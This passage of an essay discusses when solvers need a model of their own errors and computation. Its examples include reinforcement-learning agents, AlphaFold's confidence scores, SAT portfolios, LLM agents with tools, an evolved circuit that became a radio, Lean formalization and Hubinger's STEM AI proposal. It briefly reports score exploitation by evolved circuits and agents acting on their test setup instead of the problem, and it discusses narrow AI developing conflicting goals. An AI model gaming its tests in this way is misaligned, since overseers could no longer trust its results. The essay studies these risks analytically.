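Going one row higher adds two moves, but a single slip no longer leads off the cliff. The detour is therefore worthwhile if 250ε is greater than 2, which happens when ε is above 0.008, or about one random move in 125. At ε = 0.1, the learner on the edge loses about 25 to avoid a detour of 2. A calculation that also includes restarts and harmless slips gives an average return of about −50 for the edge and −22 for a path along the top row.

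This environment is closed, and the optimal value of the starting square is −13 for every solver. Even so, a solver that will make mistakes should choose a different route from one that won't. SARSA's estimates reflect those mistakes, although the program keeps no separate record of how often it makes them. If its exploration were switched off, its estimates would be wrong until it relearned them, even though the grid had not changed, while Q-learning's estimates would still be right. By this standard, SARSA has a limited model of its own policy and errors, mixed in with its model of the cliff.

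If the same random moves were caused by an icy floor instead, Q-learning would also learn the safer path, because the risk would be part of the transition rule and not the learner's policy. A designer can therefore sometimes treat the solver's errors as a feature of its surroundings instead of giving the solver a model of itself.

Exploratory slips can also be removed more simply, by gradually reducing ε to zero, in which case both learners end up with the edge path. A chess program can't switch off its misjudgements in this way. Suppose it can win by playing either 20 easy moves, with a 1% chance of a losing mistake on each, or 5 difficult moves, with a 5% chance on each. The long route succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 and the short one with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. Minimax rates both as wins, so the only reason to prefer the longer route is the program's own error rates.

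A program can sometimes correct for its own bias without measuring it. Q-learning tends to overrate states that offer many actions, because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates, and that estimate is often highest only because of noise. In an example from Sutton and Barto, going right ends the game with a reward of 0, while going left leads to a choice of actions whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right. Double Q-learning almost eliminates the problem by keeping two independent estimates, using one to pick the best action and the other to value it.

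### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold estimates its own errors for each structure it predicts. The main score, pLDDT, predicts how the structure would do on the *local distance difference test*, or lDDT. This test takes pairs of nearby atoms in the experimental structure and checks whether the prediction puts them the same distance apart, to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If two atoms are 8 ångströms apart in the experiment and 9.5 in the prediction, the error is 1.5, so the pair passes two of the four checks. The lDDT score is the percentage of checks passed across all pairs.

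*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 learns to predict this score. During training, the program predicts protein structures that are already known, and the researchers calculate the true lDDT for each amino acid. A small additional network learns to predict these values from the program's final internal features. It can then estimate the score for a new protein without an experimental structure for comparison.

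pLDDT measures only local accuracy. AlphaFold might get two compact parts of a protein right but place them wrongly relative to each other. A second score, the *predicted aligned error*, covers this case. For each pair of amino acids, it estimates how far out of place one would be, in ångströms, if we lined up the predicted and true structures at the other.

AlphaFold 3 needed a different procedure to train its confidence network. The program builds a structure by starting with random atom positions and removing the noise in many steps, but ordinary training covers only one step at a time, so it never produces a finished structure to check. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) therefore had the program generate complete structures during training, using larger steps to save time. They compared these structures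 with the experimental ones and trained the confidence network on the program's errors.

The scores are well calibrated on average. Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 on 10,795 protein chains that it had not trained on and fitted a straight line to the results:

true lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with a predicted score of 80 would have a true score of about 78.6, though individual chains vary. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounted for a little over half of the variation in accuracy.

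In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) independently checked the scores against structures from X-ray crystallography. The table gives the errors in the position of each amino acid's central carbon atom.

| pLDDT | Typical (median) error, in ångströms | Errors above 2 ångströms |
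|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

Higher scores mean smaller errors, but one in ten of the most confident positions was wrong by more than 2 ångströms, while the typical difference between two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms was 0.3 ångströms. Some errors may hardly affect the scores. *Response to Forker et al* discusses a case in which AlphaFold attached a short piece of one protein to the right region of another, but in the wrong orientation. The response suggests that predicted aligned error may not reflect this kind of mistake where the contact between the proteins is small.

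The scores mainly help the reader, such as a biologist, decide which parts of a prediction to rely on. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) released predictions for nearly all human proteins in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. Of the amino acids in those proteins, 58% had scores above 70, which indicates that the path of the chain is generally correct.

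AlphaFold's pLDDT score estimates how accurate its prediction is at each amino acid. A low score can mean that the prediction is wrong or that the region has no fixed shape, and a reader can't always tell which. Given one disordered and one ordered amino acid, the disordered one gets the lower score about 90% of the time, so pLDDT also contains information about the protein itself.

AlphaFold also uses its confidence scores to choose which structure to output. AlphaFold 2 has five trained versions of its network and selects the structure with the best predicted score. AlphaFold 3 usually picks from 25 candidates, made from five random starting points with five samples each. For antibodies, which are harder, Abramson and colleagues used 1,000 starting points, giving 5,000 candidates. Because the confidence scores affect the output, they count as a self-model. But the selected structure can't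 be better than the best candidate, and AlphaFold's choice doesn't change which structure is correct.

Jumper and colleagues also used the scores in training. They had an early version of AlphaFold 2 predict about 350,000 unknown protein structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and experimental structures. Three-quarters of the examples were predictions, and accuracy improved considerably. The filter partly made up for the lack of an independent check on the predictions, but it could not remove errors that the program was confident about.

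### Predicting which SAT solver will be fastest

SAT solvers differ greatly in which formulas they solve quickly. *SATzilla* (2011) describes a program that contains several solvers and chooses one for each formula. Its designers first run every solver on many training formulas and record the times. They then fit an *empirical hardness model* for each solver, which predicts its running time from features that are quick to calculate, such as the numbers of variables and clauses. Given a new formula, SATzilla calculates these features, predicts a time for each solver and runs the one with the shortest predicted time.

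An invented example with two solvers shows why this helps:

| | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use solver A | 10 s | 4,000 s | 4,010 s |
| Always use solver B | 2,000 s | 20 s | 2,020 s |
| Always choose correctly | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s |
| Choose correctly 90% of the time | 209 s | 418 s | 627 s |

On average (last row), the selector takes less than a third as long as the better single solver, even with one wrong choice in ten.

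SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, and *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (2011) says it had dominated recent contests. These results compare SATzilla with other teams' entries, so they don't show how much of its success came from accurate time predictions.

Calculating the features can itself take too long on a large formula, so SATzilla also predicts how long that calculation will take before starting it.

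The selector needs to choose a good solver, but it does not strictly need to predict running times. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) lists a later version, SATzilla2012, that switched to *cost-sensitive classification*. This kind of program learns directly which option to choose, and its training gives more weight to mistakes that waste more time. In the table, wrongly choosing solver A for formula 2 wastes 3,980 seconds and wrongly choosing B for formula 1 wastes 1,990, so the first mistake would count twice as much.

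Both versions use a model of the solver's own computation, since the component solvers are part of the program. This model describes the program rather than its task, as do the performance profiles that help a planner meet a deadline.

A bad prediction slows SATzilla down but doesn't change whether the formula is satisfiable. A bad confidence score can do more harm. If AlphaFold scores the wrong candidate highest, it will submit a worse structure than one it had already produced, and the mistake may go unnoticed until someone determines the structure experimentally.

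## When a general-purpose system is given a closed problem

SATzilla can only choose a program and run it on a formula. If someone instead puts the formula in a file and asks a language model whether it is satisfiable, the model may be able to open other files, write programs and decide when to stop. The formula still has the same answer, but the model can do many things besides answer. Whether a domain is closed therefore depends on how people connect the problem to the solver, what they train the solver on and how they score it.

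### One chess position, three interfaces

AlphaZero can affect a chess game only by playing legal moves, no matter what it has learned. A language model can write any text, but if the software around it accepts only legal moves and discards the rest, the model has the same limit. A language-model agent, which can use files and tools, has other actions available.

| Setup | What the solver can submit | What determines what happens next |
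|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Legal moves | The position, the game's history and the opponent |
| Language model behind a filter | Legal moves | The same |
| Language-model agent with files and tools | Moves and commands | The same, plus everything on the computer that its commands can reach |

The agent's problem state has to include the machine that runs its commands. If the agent keeps its notes there, part of the solver is in the problem state, because deleting the notes would change what the agent does later. In tests, such agents have sometimes acted on the test setup instead of the problem. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions a case from July 2026 that also affected another company.

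The formal test for policy dependence can miss this change. If every command counts as an output, two agents that submit the same commands may still get the same results, so the environment can be ordinary. But the domain is not closed, because the agent can affect the outcome by means other than its chess moves.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides such an agent into a learned core, which produces text, and a runtime, the ordinary software that turns the text into actions. The runtime holds the permissions, the stored memory and the rules for retrying and stopping. The core has access to these only if the runtime writes them into its input. If the runtime adds a line saying that the last proof failed and two attempts remain, the core has information about the solver's errors and computation that is not in the theorem. Whoever writes the runtime therefore helps decide what kind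 of self-model the agent can have.

The same paper warns that small changes to the runtime, such as a new format for stored memory, can change an agent's behaviour considerably. A test in one setup is therefore weak evidence about behaviour in another. The paper also describes a more restricted design, *bounded services*, in which a model plans or checks things while people keep the authority to act. Such a system can still influence events by persuading people or giving them bad advice. It has little opportunity to do either when its output is a legal chess move, and more when it writes a long report.

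### The circuit that became a radio

Hardware can also make the surroundings part of a problem. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Layzell wanted one that used ten transistors and reached 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that normally set the timing. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far, generated the circuits. A board of programmable switches implemented each one in hardware, and the computer measured its output over two milliseconds.

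For frequencies above 60 cycles per second, the score was:

a + k × (lowest frequency / highest frequency) × (target − |target − f|)

Here, a is the signal's strength, f is its average frequency and k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last factor is largest when f equals the target. The algorithm rewarded signal strength even if the signal was only noise, because a random circuit almost never oscillates and the search needed a starting point.

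Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits with high scores did not oscillate stably when the researchers examined them with an oscilloscope. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and these signals stayed steady long enough to score well. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The scoring formula did not require the circuit to generate the signal itself.

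In earlier experiments, some oscillator circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because it had given current a path to ground. Others failed when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

None of these circuits had a model of itself or represented the physical surroundings it depended on. A solver's physical existence can therefore matter to a task even if the solver has no information about it. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because the simulation's designer must specify in advance which influences, such as radio waves, can reach the circuit.

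Ordinary computers hide most, but not all, of this physics from the programs they run. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* gives the example of a *race condition*, in which the result of a program depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Byrnes worried that a race condition could leak information about the hardware into a system's model of the world. He suggested labelling some variables as world knowledge and others as self-knowledge, then perhaps proving mathematically that the two never mix.

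Such a leak need not affect the answer. If several processors work on one SAT formula and share learned clauses, small timing differences can change the order in which the clauses arrive, and so the course of the search, but not whether the formula is satisfiable. Timing differences are evidence about the solver's hardware, but the solver has a self-model only if it represents that evidence and uses it to choose what to do.

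### Learning from human games

AlphaZero learned chess without human games. A program trained to predict people's moves can predict them better by estimating how good the players are, since beginners and experts play differently in the same position.

Suppose that in a certain kind of position, beginners make a tempting but losing capture 60% of the time and experts make it 5% of the time. If White is equally likely to be either, the chance of the capture is:

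0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325

If White makes the capture, the probability that White is a beginner rises to:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05) ≈ 0.92

The chance of the same mistake in the next such position is then about 0.56. This is a better prediction of a human player, but it does not affect which move is best.

When the program plays White by drawing moves from its own predictions, its estimate of White's skill becomes an estimate of its own skill, because the game record now contains its moves. An early mistake makes further mistakes more likely, since the program then continues the game as a beginner would. The estimate is thus a limited model of the program's own errors, and it affects how the program plays. It describes the player rather than the role of White, because it would be wrong if an expert took over in the same position.

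Language models learn from a much wider range of human records. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that these records are already products of control, since they show how people divide up tasks, follow procedures and correct mistakes. Training on them gives a model a head start when someone later connects it to tools. But the paper warns that such a model may discuss plans fluently and still estimate its own abilities poorly. Some of its apparent self-knowledge may be knowledge of people, as the overestimates of running time suggested.

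### Who writes the theorem?

A proof checker applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof. This can keep the solver and its training data out of the result only if the checker is sound and the formal statement means what people intended. The evolved circuits show why soundness matters, since a program that searches for a high score can get one by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

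Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor also warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a certified statement may not mean what a reader thinks it does.

The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a file defines "prime" as any positive whole number, the statement becomes trivial to prove, because every even number n greater than 2 equals 1 + (n − 1), and a sound kernel would accept the proof. A solver that writes the statement and definitions as well as the proof therefore helps set the standard by which people judge its work. People can prevent this by fixing the statement and definitions in advance, so that the solver can submit only a proof.

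A different mismatch appeared in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In September 2026, the company published a paper claiming to prove that some solutions break down after a finite time, along with a Lean version of the proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean version was not a faithful translation, because the written claim in Lemma 8.6 is stronger than the one proved in Lean. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

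The mismatch between the Lean code and the paper probably does not invalidate the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the kernel checked a different proof from the one in the paper.

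### STEM AI

Some researchers have considered deliberately restricting a powerful system to closed problems. Hubinger (2020) describes one version, *STEM AI*, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that its computations involved nothing outside those subjects.

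The main attraction is that the system would not need to model people. Without a detailed understanding of human behaviour, it would be much less able to deceive anyone. Hubinger also suggests that modelling agents such as humans makes a system more likely to become an agent itself, so leaving them out could make the system easier to keep safe. It could still do very valuable work, such as curing diseases.

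However, restricting the subject matter is not enough. Hubinger thinks the STEM models with the best possible performance would probably have goals that conflict with people's, because things like resources are useful for almost any goal. A model that thinks only about its permitted problems could also create another model that thinks about the outside world. For instance, designing a good theorem prover looks like pure computer science, but the resulting program might not stay within mathematics.

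He sees two possible remedies. Developers could try to keep the model from developing any internal search for ways to achieve goals, or they could allow such a search but make sure it judges each answer by a fixed standard rather than by the answer's later consequences. Training on mathematics does not automatically provide either remedy.

Hubinger also doubts whether a STEM AI would be useful enough. Many tasks, including making other AI systems act as people want, require knowledge of people. A STEM AI could speed up technology, and with it the development of dangerous AI, without helping to make that AI safe. He mentions using it for technologies that might help indirectly, such as simulating a human brain, but is unsure whether this would work.

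The training material is another difficulty. Scientific papers contain traces of their authors, who explain why they chose a method, thank colleagues and argue with rivals. Newer papers also describe AI systems, which now produce some mathematics. A model trained on this literature could learn that machines write proofs, and perhaps infer that it is such a machine. Developers could train it only on formal statements and proofs, with names and comments removed, but it would lose the explanations that make the literature useful.

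AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be extremely useful when there is plenty of data and a clear measure of success. It is less clear whether a narrow system would work for the hardest mathematics, since developers have increasingly used general systems there.

### Mathematics from general models

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The next year, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of six. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) contrasts AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind built specifically for mathematics, with OpenAI's general-purpose language model. Jerry Tworek, a researcher at OpenAI, said the model had received very little training aimed at the contest and came from the same reinforcement learning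 system as the company's new general agent.

OpenAI has continued in this direction, using mathematics partly to test systems that it intends to use for other things. In April 2026, its researcher Sebastian Bubeck described the company's training methods as general, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company uses open research problems to evaluate its models during development. While testing an unreleased model this way, the company found a disproof of a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős.

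The largest example so far came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (Free Press Journal) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of these families, about 234 problems, or 6% of those posed. Most of the other results cover special cases.

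About 42% of the main results have complete Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, when nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were less worried about a major result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's mathematical library, so there is little room for a misleading translation. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs.

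OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error and has corrected others. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

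Readers can learn little from the proofs about the setup that produced them. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it has published prompts for only ten of the proofs. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Infobae reports that some mathematicians suspect the model chose some of the questions itself, because they were so specialized. If it did, its output affected which problems it received, though not whether each theorem was true.

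These results show that general models can do advanced mathematics, but they don't show that a model has to be general to do it. However, a company that already has a capable general model has less reason to build a separate STEM AI. If it uses the general model instead, its mathematical results come from a system that has also learned about people, computers and AI.

### Not needing a self-model and not having one

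Because a kernel receives no information about a proof's author, a successful check does not show whether that author has a self-model.

A program that takes an input, carries out a fixed computation and returns an output can still represent itself during that computation. Byrnes originally gave any such program as an example of a self-unaware system, because its answer is the same wherever it runs. He later added a note to *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* saying that this was wrong by his own definition.

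A general model can also acquire a self-model from training on other problems. If that training includes tasks with deadlines, tools or other agents, a representation of its own speed or likely errors may improve its results on them. The model keeps the parameters it learned when someone gives it a theorem to prove. The proof doesn't require a self-model, but the model may still use one to decide which approach to try or when to give up.

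Finding out whether a model has a self-model requires examining more than its answers to closed problems. Researchers could look inside the model for a representation of itself and alter it to see whether the model's choices change. They could also keep the theorem the same and change only what the model is told about its remaining time or past errors. If its choices change appropriately, that is evidence that it can use information about itself. If they don't, it may still have a self-model that the problem gave it no reason to use.
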